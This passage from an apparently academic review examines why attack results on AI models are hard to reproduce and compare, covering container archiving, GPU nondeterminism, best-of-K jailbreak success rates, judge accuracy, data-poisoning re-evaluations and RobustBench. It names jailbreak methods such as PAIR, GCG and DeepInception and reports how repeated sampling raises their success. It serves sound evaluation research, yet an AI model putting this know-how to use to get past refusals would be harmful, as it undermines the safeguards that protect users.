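For 15 pairs of defences, Sharma and colleagues compared their findings with earlier studies of whether the two defences interfere with each other. Their findings agreed with at least one earlier study on 13 pairs and contradicted at least one on three, with one pair counted in both groups because the earlier studies disagreed. Some earlier conclusions were untested predictions, and others came from different datasets or versions of the defences, so the contradictions don't show that anyone made a mistake.

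The weakest effects may also be noise. Landseer counts a change of more than 2% as interference, but Sharma and colleagues describe differences of up to 3% as typical variation between runs of the same program. Changes above 5%, which they class as severe, are more convincing.

An attack could also use the three folders, reading the victim model and test images from `/data`, taking its budget from `/config` and writing altered images to `/output`. A judge in a separate container could then count the successes, so the attack's developers would no longer be scoring their own work.

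### Archiving an image and sharing its recipe

Authors can share a container by archiving the finished image or by publishing the Dockerfile so that others can rebuild it. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) shows by experiment that these two methods are very different, although some guides treat them as equivalent. For example, Peikert and colleagues, whom the paper quotes, wrote in a 2021 guide for psychologists that either method guarantees the same computing environment.

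Researchers repeated 5,298 Docker builds less than two years after they had succeeded on GitHub between July and October 2023. Only 3,836, or 72%, still worked. The researchers also tried to download the original images to check whether the rebuilt ones were the same. They knew where the projects had published 3,620 of the originals, but 2,079 of those were gone.

They managed to compare the installed packages in 1,096 pairs of old and rebuilt images.

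| How closely the packages matched | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical versions | 70 | 6% |
| At most small updates, such as 2.6.0 to 2.6.1 | 271 | 25% |
| No change of major version, such as 2 to 3 | 406 | 37% |
| Same packages, whatever the version | 573 | 52% |

Each row includes the images in the rows above it. Most packages changed little, and in half of the images, fewer than 3% of packages differed by more than a small update. An attack result can still hold after many such changes, but a second team that gets a different number will have to work out whether one of them caused the difference.

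A rough comparison of these figures suggests that an image is a much better record than its recipe if it survives. Only about 43% of the published images were still available. For the 1,541 that Malka and colleagues could download, the recipe still built in 1,116 cases and gave identical package versions in 70, less than 5% of the total.

Owners routinely delete images from public registries, the usual place for sharing them, so storing an image there is a less reliable way to preserve a software environment indefinitely than Deutsch and Roth expected. The 57% loss probably overstates the risk for research, because many of the deleted images were likely routine builds that nobody meant to keep. Authors can avoid most of the risk by exporting the image to a file and storing it in the kind of permanent archive that conferences require for code.

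#### Building the same image twice

Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, ran a stricter test on 2,000 GitHub projects that had changed a Dockerfile in 2024. Only 1,123 (56%) produced an image. Malka and colleagues had a higher success rate partly because they started with builds that had worked before. Some of Solarin's failures were also unrelated to the Dockerfile, such as projects that were no longer accessible.

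Solarin then built each working image twice with the same tools. The two copies were bit-for-bit identical for 30 images (2.7%). Standardising the timestamps made the copies identical for another 209 (18.6%), but the remaining 884 still differed.

Most of the differences came from file dates, file order, installation logs and leftover temporary files, which would not affect an attack. Identical rebuilds still matter to a researcher who is about to run a stranger's attack program. If anyone can rebuild the image and get the same digest, the researcher knows that the published image contains exactly what the Dockerfile describes.

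#### How much pinning helps

The usual advice is to pin versions, which means naming an exact version of everything the Dockerfile installs. Malka and colleagues found that this and other recommended practices help only a little. Together, the practices accounted for about 5% of the variation in whether an image could be rebuilt and 12% of the variation in how many packages changed version. Docker's official images, which experts maintain, did better than the rest, with 106 of 121 still building.

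The weak effect has plausible explanations. A Dockerfile may pin the packages it names but not their dependencies. Pinning can even break a build, because some Linux distributions remove old package versions from their servers. The advice is also easy to follow only in part. Solarin recommends pinning the base image and does so by digest in one example, but the paper's template for a reproducible Dockerfile starts from `python:3.12-slim` with no digest.

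Authors should archive the image and publish the Dockerfile. A second team should run the image first. But images are large, hard to inspect, usually tied to one type of processor and impractical to modify. Researchers need the Dockerfile to test the attack on a new model or move it to newer hardware.

#### Functional package managers

The functional package managers Nix and Guix offer a more reliable recipe. They build each piece of software in isolation from a description that lists all its inputs, including the source code, the compiler and the other packages it uses. They store the result under a name that contains a hash of those inputs, so changing any input produces a new name and leaves the old version in place.

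With Nix or Guix, a research project can name one dated revision of the whole package collection. Someone who builds the project years later then requests the same inputs, whereas a typical Dockerfile installs whatever package versions the servers offer that day. Malka and colleagues cite recent experiments that support the reliability of this approach. Nix and Guix can produce ordinary container images, so a team reproducing the work can still use Docker without learning a new tool.

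The main obstacle to using a package manager like Nix or Guix is probably that researchers have to learn it. The old source code must also remain available somewhere. Much GPU software is proprietary, so a package manager can check that it has the right file but can't rebuild that file from source. For most attack papers, an archived image with a carefully pinned Dockerfile is a reasonable compromise. Nix or Guix makes more sense for a benchmark that people will maintain for years.

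### What stays outside the container

A container uses the host computer's operating system kernel and GPU driver, so an old image can fail on a new machine even if every file in it is intact. Deutsch and Roth give the example of a new GPU that requires a recent version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for GPU computing, while the model in the image needs a version of PyTorch too old to work with that version of CUDA. The image's authors can update it, but this changes the software it was supposed to preserve. Otherwise, the team reproducing the work has to find an old GPU.

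More often, the image runs but the numbers differ slightly, because GPUs add numbers in different orders. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits per number and is common for language models. Near 1, BF16 can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Consider the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

$$(0.0016+0.0027)+1 \;\rightarrow\; 1.0078 \qquad\qquad (0.0016+1)+0.0027 \;\rightarrow\; 1$$

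In the first order, the two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up. In the second, neither is large enough by itself to change the rounded total. With 32 bits per number, both orders give the same answer in this case.

#### The same model on different GPUs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers often make it choose the most probable token at every step, which should give the same answer each time. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* by running three models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with identical software, the same questions and the BF16 number format. The answer text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of questions, depending on the model and the question set.

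The differences arise when two tokens are almost equally probable. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap in log probability between the top two tokens and found that about 1% of gaps were smaller than 0.1. Changing the GPU typically shifted the gap by about 0.06, enough to change which token ranked first in some of these close cases. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the rest of the answer can be very different.

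If each token has a chance $p$ of changing, the chance of at least one change in an answer of $L$ tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

The measured gaps and shifts suggest a $p$ of very roughly 0.3%. A 200-token answer would then differ about 45% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 95%. Cooper and colleagues use a more careful version of this calculation, and its predictions were usually about the right size, though typically somewhat too high.

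A different text may still be equally correct, or equally harmful, so a paper's main result varies less than the text does. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 setups, with two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at once and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The largest standard deviation in accuracy was about nine percentage points, for a model that writes long chains of reasoning. This was on a test of 30 questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, where nine points is fewer than three questions. On a set of 500 mathematics questions, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

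#### How often refusals change

A jailbreak's success depends on whether the model refuses. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batch size alone can change that. In the first experiment, on three small models, automatic scoring suggested that 0.51% of the results on safety questions changed. Kadadekar read 63 of these apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. The others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

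Across 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Even the highest rate would change about one result in a test of 50 requests, which is much less than the ordinary sampling error. If a jailbreak paper reports 90% and a second team finds 60%, batch size does not explain the difference.

Jailbreaks could be more sensitive than these results suggest. Some attacks adjust a prompt until the model barely complies, so a rounding difference could bring back the refusal. Kadadekar's test included jailbreak-style prompts, but none adjusted in this way. In an image attack with 100 steps, the rounding error from each step feeds into the next, so errors can build up even though there is no long text.

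#### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The simplest remedy is to calculate in 32-bit precision. Yuan and colleagues' method stores the weights in 16 bits but does the arithmetic in 32. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, it reduced the share of differing answers to about 0.5% or less. Higher precision makes changes rarer but can't rule them out, because some gaps between token scores are always smaller than the remaining error. Cooper and colleagues found that the number of changed tokens falls only in proportion to the error, so a tenth of the error leaves about a tenth as many changes.

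Their own method fixes the order of addition in the layers that do most of the computation. Those layers then gave identical results on all three GPUs, and answers were the same in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In the twelfth, the answer text for one question differed because of the attention step, which they hadn't changed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which studies variation in token probabilities, also names attention as a source of differences between runs. Of Kadadekar's 55 most suspicious cases, 22 changed again with standard software and none did with software that keeps the arithmetic the same for every batch size.

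Both remedies slow the victim model and change it slightly. A service that normally runs in BF16 may behave a little differently from the 32-bit version in the paper. This difference seems acceptable for comparing attacks, but less so for claims about how vulnerable a deployed system is.

Researchers who don't control the arithmetic can at least report the GPU, the number format and the batch size. Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs with random sampling where resources allow, reported with an average and error bars, and 32-bit arithmetic for single runs. Researchers who publish attacks could also repeat a small part of the experiment on a second type of GPU, which would give readers a realistic idea of how far their own results might differ.

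#### Clocks and remote services

Results can differ between machines because of the prompt as well as the hardware. Llama 3.2, one of the models Cooper and colleagues tested, normally receives the current date in its prompt. When an experiment ran past midnight, some GPUs received a different prompt from others, and up to 37.6% of answers differed when they would otherwise have matched. A container takes its date from the host computer, so an image would not have prevented this. The researchers fixed the problem by setting a constant date.

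A container's clearest limit is that it can't preserve remote services. If a test sends prompts to a commercial model or uses one as the judge, the image preserves the program that sends the request but not the model that answers. Authors can save every prompt and reply in the output folder, with the date and the model's name. A second team can't repeat the attack from those records, but it can apply a different judge to the same replies and check how the authors calculated their success rate.

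## Why attack results from different papers cannot be compared

Two papers can rank the same attacks in opposite orders because they allow different numbers of attempts per request, even if both report their results honestly and anyone can reproduce them. Suppose two teams test the same two jailbreaks on the same victim, with the same 100 requests and the same judge, and both release everything in a working container image. Attack A always succeeds on 40 of the requests and never on the other 60. Attack B has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt, whatever the request. The team that makes one attempt per request reports 40% for A and about 5% for B. The team that makes up to 50 attempts per request reports 40% for A and about 92% for B.

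Besides the number of attempts, authors choose their own test cases, victim models, judges, limits on how much an attack may change the input, and rules for when it stops. They also decide how carefully to tune the older attacks that they compare with their own. Re-evaluations since 2020 have found that most of these choices can change a success rate by tens of percentage points, and several can reverse a ranking.

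### Success within K attempts

Many jailbreak papers count a request as a success if any of several attempts works. Write $q_i$ for request $i$, $y_{it}$ for the victim's response to it on attempt $t$, and $J$ for the judge, which returns 1 for a success. With up to $K$ attempts per request,

$$\text{ASR}_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,J(q_i,y_{it})=1\text{ for at least one }t\le K\,\big]$$

where the bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, as before. If the attempts on a request are independent and each has the same chance $p$ of success, then

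$$P(\text{success within }K\text{ attempts})=1-(1-p)^K$$

because the attack fails only if all $K$ attempts fail. For $p=0.01$, the chance of success is 1% with one attempt, 10% with ten, about 60% with 90 and 98% with 392. The attack is no better at the end of that list than at the beginning.

A judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks, then after 90 attempts per request it will have recorded a false success on about 60% of the requests on which the attack never works.

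Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, while an older jailbreak, GCG, succeeded on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new jailbreak sampled 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, whereas GCG sampled only one. The new jailbreak may still be better, but the 58-point gap is poor evidence of that.

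Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests in each of 49 configurations of the victim model. In nearly all the configurations, about 20% of individual responses succeeded, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the victim model's word sampling became more random. The randomness spread the successes over more requests, so fewer requests had almost no chance of success, which is also how attacks A and B differ in the example above.

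An obvious control is to send the plain request, without any attack, as many times as the attack is tried. In a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues took the best of about 50 responses for each jailbreak but only one response to each plain request. When Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled 50 responses to each plain request, at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, and most of the others had scored below 60%. This suggests that much of the jailbreaks' apparent success came from the extra attempts, though it doesn't prove that the jailbreaks added nothing, because the two studies used different judges.

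### Eight jailbreaks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of eight jailbreaks, mentioned earlier, covers the effects of both judges and budgets. They tested the jailbreaks on three small models with public weights (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using 50 requests from a version of AdvBench, a widely used collection, with near-duplicates removed.

Three judges scored the results. The first, keyword matching, counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier that Huang and colleagues had trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The third was the language model Qwen3-30B, which rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The table gives each attack's success rate over all 150 combinations of request and victim.

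| Jailbreak | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The researchers read the 50 responses selected for Vicuna under the low-resource language attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those responses contained no refusal but were no help to anyone, which helps explain why the attack fell from first place to last.

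The rest of the ranking changes too. The rank correlation between the keyword and Qwen3-30B columns is about −0.45, so attacks that did well under one judge tended to do badly under the other. The judges also can't be put in order from lenient to strict. DeepInception never succeeded according to the classifier but succeeded in more than a third of cases according to Qwen3-30B, and the in-context attack scored slightly higher with Qwen3-30B than with keyword matching.

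#### Changing the number of attempts

In a second experiment, on Vicuna alone with Qwen3-30B as the judge, Nguyen and colleagues changed the budgets of two attacks. They raised DeepInception's budget from one response per request to five, and cut rewriting's from five separate searches of up to five rounds each to one such search.

| | DeepInception | Rewriting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original budgets | 32% | 64% | Rewriting leads by 32 points |
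| Revised budgets | 66% | 16% | Rewriting trails by 50 points |

Nguyen and colleagues ran no significance tests. With 50 requests, the standard error of each difference is roughly nine points, so the choice of requests alone probably didn't cause the reversal. But they ran each experiment only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. Rewriting lost four of its five starting points along with most of its responses, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these two losses. Even the revised budgets are equal only in the number of responses, because rewriting makes extra calls to a model to revise its prompts.

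The simple formula overestimates DeepInception's improvement. If every request had a 32% chance of success per attempt, at least one of five attempts would succeed 85% of the time, but the measured rate was 66%. A likely reason is that some requests are much harder than others. Repeated attempts help little with requests that almost always fail, so applying the formula to an average success rate usually gives too high a prediction.

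In a third experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 plain requests to Llama 2, 100 times each, at the default temperature of the software running the model. In the main test, with one response per request, the success rate was 0% by all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. One author read the responses and put the rate at roughly 42%, but without a written definition of success. Some responses that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request.

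The study's largest weakness is that nobody checked its judges against independent human labels. The 2.7% might therefore be too low as a measure of harmful help, and the 96.0% is clearly too high. Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for PAP, which came first when the same model was the judge, but it guided the search in PAIR too, which came only sixth. Three small models and 50 requests can't support a general ranking of the attacks, and Nguyen and colleagues don't offer one, but the study shows convincingly that rankings depend on the procedure.

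### Checking judges against people

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared judges with human labels in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. According to *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024), when they began work on jailbreaks they tried to reproduce a paper that reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 with a translation attack. GPT-4 responded, but its answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The original paper had illustrated its result with the beginning of a response that looked like dangerous instructions, but the full responses that Souly and colleagues obtained contained nothing usable. The replication failed because of a disagreement over what counted as success, which rerunning the original code would not have settled.

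To find out which automated judges could be trusted, Souly and colleagues compared the scores of nine judges with the median human rating for each of 1,361 responses. They paid five people to rate the responses from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). The responses came from 17 jailbreaks, 60 requests and four victim models. The researchers included Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, because the other three produced too few harmful answers. The table shows seven of the nine judges.

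| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| Judge from the PAIR paper | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned model | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, written rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The rank correlation measures how well each judge ordered the jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Keyword matching had a moderate tendency to rank better jailbreaks lower, much as it did relative to Qwen3-30B in Nguyen and colleagues' table. Random errors would have produced a correlation near zero, so the negative correlation needs another explanation.

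Souly and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks which overcome refusals also tend to make the target model less capable. They tested this with 37 jailbreaks. One of the models they used, Dolphin, answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so any drop in the quality of its answers must come from the jailbreak's effect on its abilities. The jailbreaks that most often avoided refusals in other models tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's scores on 171 harmless multiple-choice questions. Scoring attacks only by whether the model refuses therefore favours the attacks that are most likely to make its answers worse.

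Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks with 313 requests on three models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B), and most scored well below their published success rates. Part of the drop occurs because their score is an average of graded ratings. A response rated 0.6 counts as 0.6, while a paper that counts successes might count the same response as 1. The choice of models may explain some of the rest.

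#### Newer judges

Current judges are much better than keyword matching, though they still disagree. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six of them on two sets of human-labelled responses, one of 400 and one of 330. Five of the six need a language model, and Mu used the same one for all five so that only their methods would differ. The best judge, JADES, matched the human labels on 92% of the first set and 95% of the second. StrongREJECT's rubric matched them on 90% and 93%.

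JADES introduced the first of those sets, which could have given it an advantage. But it also came first on the other set, which a rival judge's paper introduced. Both sets are in English only.

High agreement can hide a lot of errors. On the second set, the judge from JailbreakBench, a shared benchmark, agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time. Its published scores imply that it counted 85 of the 330 responses as successes, compared with 73 in the human labels, so its ASR would be 26% instead of 22%. The two rates are close because the judge made errors in both directions, which partly cancelled. Of its 85 successes, 30 were false, and it missed 18 real ones.

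Another set of responses might not be so lucky. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. On average, as Chouldechova and colleagues show for a single attempt per request, the measured rate will be

$$E[\text{ASR}]=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

One paper gives an example of two equally vulnerable victims, each with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge accepts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures for the first victim, the measured ASR is 46%. If it accepts 90% and 30% for the second, the measured ASR is 60%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

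A judge's error rate can vary with the attack as well as the victim model. Some jailbreaks confuse the victim into producing nonsense, which common judges can mistake for success, so the success rates of these attacks may be overstated more than those of other attacks. Authors would need to report the judge's error rates separately for each attack and victim, because using the same judge for every attack or quoting its overall accuracy doesn't correct for these differences.

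### Test cases, victims and the size of the change

The choice of test requests affects the measured success rate even when the judge makes no mistakes. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so a victim model that handles this one subject unusually well or badly can shift the result by almost five percentage points. Other collections contain requests that aren't harmful. The set by Chu and colleagues includes ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not. Between 31% and 52% of that set's 160 requests succeeded without any attack, depending on the victim model.

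The strongest attack can also vary with the model being attacked, as *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found when it compared four families of attacks. A simple attack with a single attempt succeeded 7.63% of the time against Fable 5.1, within one percentage point of a much more elaborate search, but 3.00% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.42% against Fable 5. A paper that tested only one of these models could reach quite different conclusions about whether the elaborate search was worth the extra effort, depending on which one it chose.

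Those percentages also can't be compared with Nguyen and colleagues' results, because they are shares of attempts rather than requests. If ten attempts on each of 100 requests give ten successes in total, all on different requests, the rate is 1% by attempt and 10% by request. Papers also often leave out smaller details of the victim model. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) mentions quantisation, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the template that formats a conversation.

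#### Data poisoning

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) showed how much these choices matter for attacks on training data. They recreated the original tests of four poisoning attacks on image classifiers as faithfully as they could, but ran 100 trials of each, with the images, the categories and one of ten trained models chosen at random every time. The attacks succeeded in 92%, 88%, 86% and 69% of trials. The researchers then changed one part of each test at a time.

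Replacing the victim with ResNet-18, a more common design, reduced the weakest attack's success rate from 69% to as little as 18%. Three attacks fell below 20% when the victim's design differed from the one the attacker had prepared for. The original papers also differed widely in how much they allowed the images to be changed. Feature collision had no fixed limit and could make a photograph of a cat unrecognisable, although the poisoned images were supposed to look normal. Convex polytope could change each colour value by up to 25.5 steps out of 255. All four attacks became weaker under the common limit of 8 steps.

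These two attacks did best in the recreated tests, but their order depends on the conditions:

| Test | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Recreated original set-ups | 92% | 88% |
| The same with more usual training methods | 51% | 19% |
| Common benchmark, CIFAR-10 | 22% | 33% |
| Common benchmark, TinyImageNet | 49% | 14% |

The benchmark rows are for victims that the attacker knows completely. Convex polytope's lead on CIFAR-10 could be luck, since the standard error of the 11-point difference is about six points. Feature collision's lead on TinyImageNet, which has more categories, is much too large to be luck. Which attack did better also changed with the size of the training set, even when the attacker always poisoned 1% of it. Papers normally state a poisoning budget as a percentage, so tests in two papers with the same stated budget may not be comparable.

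The original experiments were often small. The papers on feature collision and convex polytope used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always on the same trained models, and another ran ten trials on CIFAR-10. With ten trials and a true success rate of 69%, the standard error is about 15 points. The original experiments also mostly used particular pairs of categories, such as frogs and airplanes, and success rates changed dramatically when Schwarzschild and colleagues drew the pairs at random. They attribute the small samples to the computation needed to retrain the victim model for every trial, which also limited their own study to 100 trials.

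### Weakly tuned baselines and stopping rules

A new attack has to look better than older ones to be worth a paper, and its authors usually run the older ones themselves. They have much more reason to tune their own attack carefully than to tune the older ones. This can bias the comparison without any dishonesty, because using an older attack's default settings seems fair.

In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined how fairly transfer attacks had been compared. In these attacks, the attacker prepares altered images on one classifier and uses them against another. They compared 23 attacks on 5,000 images, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and judged only about half of earlier comparisons to be fair. For example, VT, a 2021 method, had appeared to beat DI, from 2019, but VT used 20 copies of each image while DI used one.

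| | VT (2021) | DI (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| VT with 20 copies, DI with one | 68.62% | 65.38% |
| Both with 20 copies | 68.62% | 76.46% |

With 5,000 images, neither difference is likely to be sampling error. These figures are for one pair of classifiers, but Zhao and colleagues found that DI matched or beat the later attacks of the same type whenever all used the same number of copies. Two years of apparent progress on this type of attack may have come largely from using more copies.

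A stricter threat model can also make an older attack look worse than a newer one. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers whose inner workings the attacker can't see, re-examined ODS-RGF, which had been compared with the older Square Attack. ODS-RGF used four other classifiers to prepare its images, while Square Attack used none. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries to the target classifier on average, and Square Attack needed 2,317. When Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four classifiers, using a simple idea already in the literature, Square Attack needed only 117 queries and succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7%.

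#### When an attack stops

Many papers stop every attack after the same number of optimisation steps, which can be unfair because some attacks take longer per step and some are still improving when they have to stop. Suya and colleagues compared two transfer attacks, SMI-FGSM and MIDI-FGSM, first by steps and then by time. SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead after 100 steps, but MIDI-FGSM is nearly twice as fast and did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images. MIDI-FGSM's success rate was below 20% after 40 steps, which was the usual limit for this kind of test, but reached nearly 80% with enough steps.

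Running every attack for as long as possible wouldn't be a perfect rule either. Against a victim trained to resist attacks, one method did best after about ten steps and then got worse. Zhao and colleagues also saw some attacks peak early and decline. The attacker can't easily tell when to stop, because success on the attacker's own classifier reaches 100% almost at once and reveals little about success on the victim.

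Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until their success levels off and comparing them by running time. Time is closer to what a real attacker cares about, but it depends on the hardware and on how efficient each program is. Zhao and colleagues suggest publishing the success rate at each number of steps. This seems safer because readers can choose their own stopping point and see whether the ranking would change.

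Easy tests can hide differences between attacks. Almost every attack that Suya and colleagues tested against ordinary classifiers succeeded nearly 100% of the time with a generous perturbation limit of 16/255. Halving the limit reduced some attacks' success rates to below 60% and changed the attacks' relative performance.

#### One attack with many success rates

A jailbreak paper often describes a family of attacks with several adjustable settings, and later authors have to choose one version as their baseline. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) ran one such attack in 36 configurations on 100 requests.

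| Victim | Best configuration | Average of all 36 | At least one of the 36 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

An attack's success rate can vary considerably even within its recommended settings. With the same number of rounds, PAIR's three templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests to Mistral-7B. A new attack that succeeds on 60% would beat PAIR with either of the first two templates but not with the third.

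Maple and colleagues want authors to publish the whole range, including a measure of how far the best configuration exceeds the average:

$$\text{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

For Mistral-7B this is (81 − 15.9)/81, or about 0.80. Publishing every configuration's result is a good idea, but the summary number is less useful because the average depends on which configurations the researchers include. Many of the 36 rarely worked, and leaving those out would have raised the average without changing the attack. The last column of the table is also a success rate with 36 attempts, so some of the rise from 81% to 100% may come from trying again. Repeating the best configuration 36 times would show how much.

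### Different quantities and bad measurements

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a comparison of success rates can fail. Researchers may have measured different quantities, or measured the same quantity inaccurately. To illustrate the first, they imagine a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one. Larger samples and better records would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

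The probability that an attack success rate (ASR) estimates depends on what counts as success, which requests matter, what the attacker may do, and how the results of several attempts are combined. The chance that one response succeeds is a different quantity from the chance that at least one of 392 does. Success rates under perturbation limits of 8/255 and 25.5/255 also estimate different quantities. Measurement can also be poor, as when a judge misapplies the agreed definition, the requests aren't harmful, or the experiment has only ten trials.

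Some causes of incomparable results can mean either that two teams measured different things or that one measured badly. If one team counts every answer that isn't a refusal and another counts only useful harmful answers, they are measuring different things, and both judges might be accurate. If both teams want to count useful harmful answers but one uses keyword matching, that team has measured badly. A weakly tuned baseline is a bad measurement if the paper claims to beat the best version of an old attack, but a reasonable one if the paper says its claim covers only the default settings.

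A perfect code release makes bad measurement much easier to fix, because other researchers can find bugs, replace a poor judge, add trials or tune an old attack properly. But it cannot make two different quantities comparable. If Huang and colleagues' artifacts ran flawlessly on every computer, they would produce 89% and 31% again, and a reader would still not know which attack is better given the same number of attempts. To find out, someone has to decide what to compare and rerun at least one of the attacks.

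Released code can at least reveal the mismatch if it includes the calculation of the attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define this rate ambiguously and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation.

A detailed log can sometimes save the trouble of a new experiment. Suppose the authors saved $N$ independent responses to a request, and the judge accepted $c$ of them. The estimated chance of success within a smaller number of attempts $K$ is the chance that a random selection of $K$ responses includes at least one success:

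$$1-\binom{N-c}{K}\Big/\binom{N}{K}$$

If four of 100 attempts at a request succeed, a best-of-100 test counts the request as a full success. The estimated success rate from the same log is 4% for one attempt and 35% for ten. Averaging the ten-attempt estimates over all requests lets a reader compare the attack with another paper's best-of-ten result, if both papers use the same target model, requests and judge.

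A single-response success rate can be estimated from 50 responses per request, but one response per request can't show what 50 would have achieved. The estimate fails for attacks that stop at the first success or base each attempt on earlier ones, because their responses are not independent. Few papers keep records detailed enough for this estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not enough.

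## What shared benchmarks fix and what they leave open

Shared benchmarks work well for removing differences with a simple cause, such as two papers using different perturbation limits. They are less useful for explaining why attacks failed, since a high robustness score may only mean that the benchmark's attacks don't suit the model.

### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues give all the classifiers on a RobustBench leaderboard the same perturbation limit, for example 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Running strong attacks on 50,000 ImageNet pictures would take too long, so they drew 5,000 at random and published the list. ImageNet classifiers still shrink or crop pictures in different ways before classifying them, so the same limit lets the attacker change more pixels on some models than on others.

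Every model also faces the same attack, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of APGD, which follows the model's gradient and adjusts its step size automatically. FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and Square Attack tries random changes without using the gradient.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. DeepSec, an earlier benchmark, reported averages over several attacks, which can be badly misleading. If one attack breaks every image and another breaks none, the average robust accuracy is 50%, but an attacker would use the first and reduce accuracy to 0%.

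Authors who want a place on the leaderboard must share their weights with the organisers, though not necessarily with the public. The organisers may temporarily list a model without its weights, but they mark its result as unverified and can remove it later. With the weights, running AutoAttack on a typical robust CIFAR-10 model takes about 12 hours on one GPU.

More than 80 of the models are free to download, which also helps people who design attacks. Researchers used to test new attacks mostly on two well-known models per dataset. On one of these models, the best and second-best attacks differ by only 0.03 percentage points, so ranking first on it means very little.

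Croce and colleagues originally pinned exact library versions because different versions of PyTorch and its image tools changed clean accuracy on ImageNet by up to 0.16 points, probably by resizing images slightly differently. Their current requirements list accepts any recent version of PyTorch and pins only AutoAttack, so small differences could return. These would matter only when comparing models with nearly equal leaderboard scores.

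Shared code can also spread a mistake to every entry. In May 2022 the organisers removed an unnecessary resizing step from a separate test, which uses non-adversarial image corruptions such as fog, and the top two models swapped places. That single correction updated the whole ranking, while the same mistake in one paper's private code might have gone unnoticed.

#### Which defences qualify

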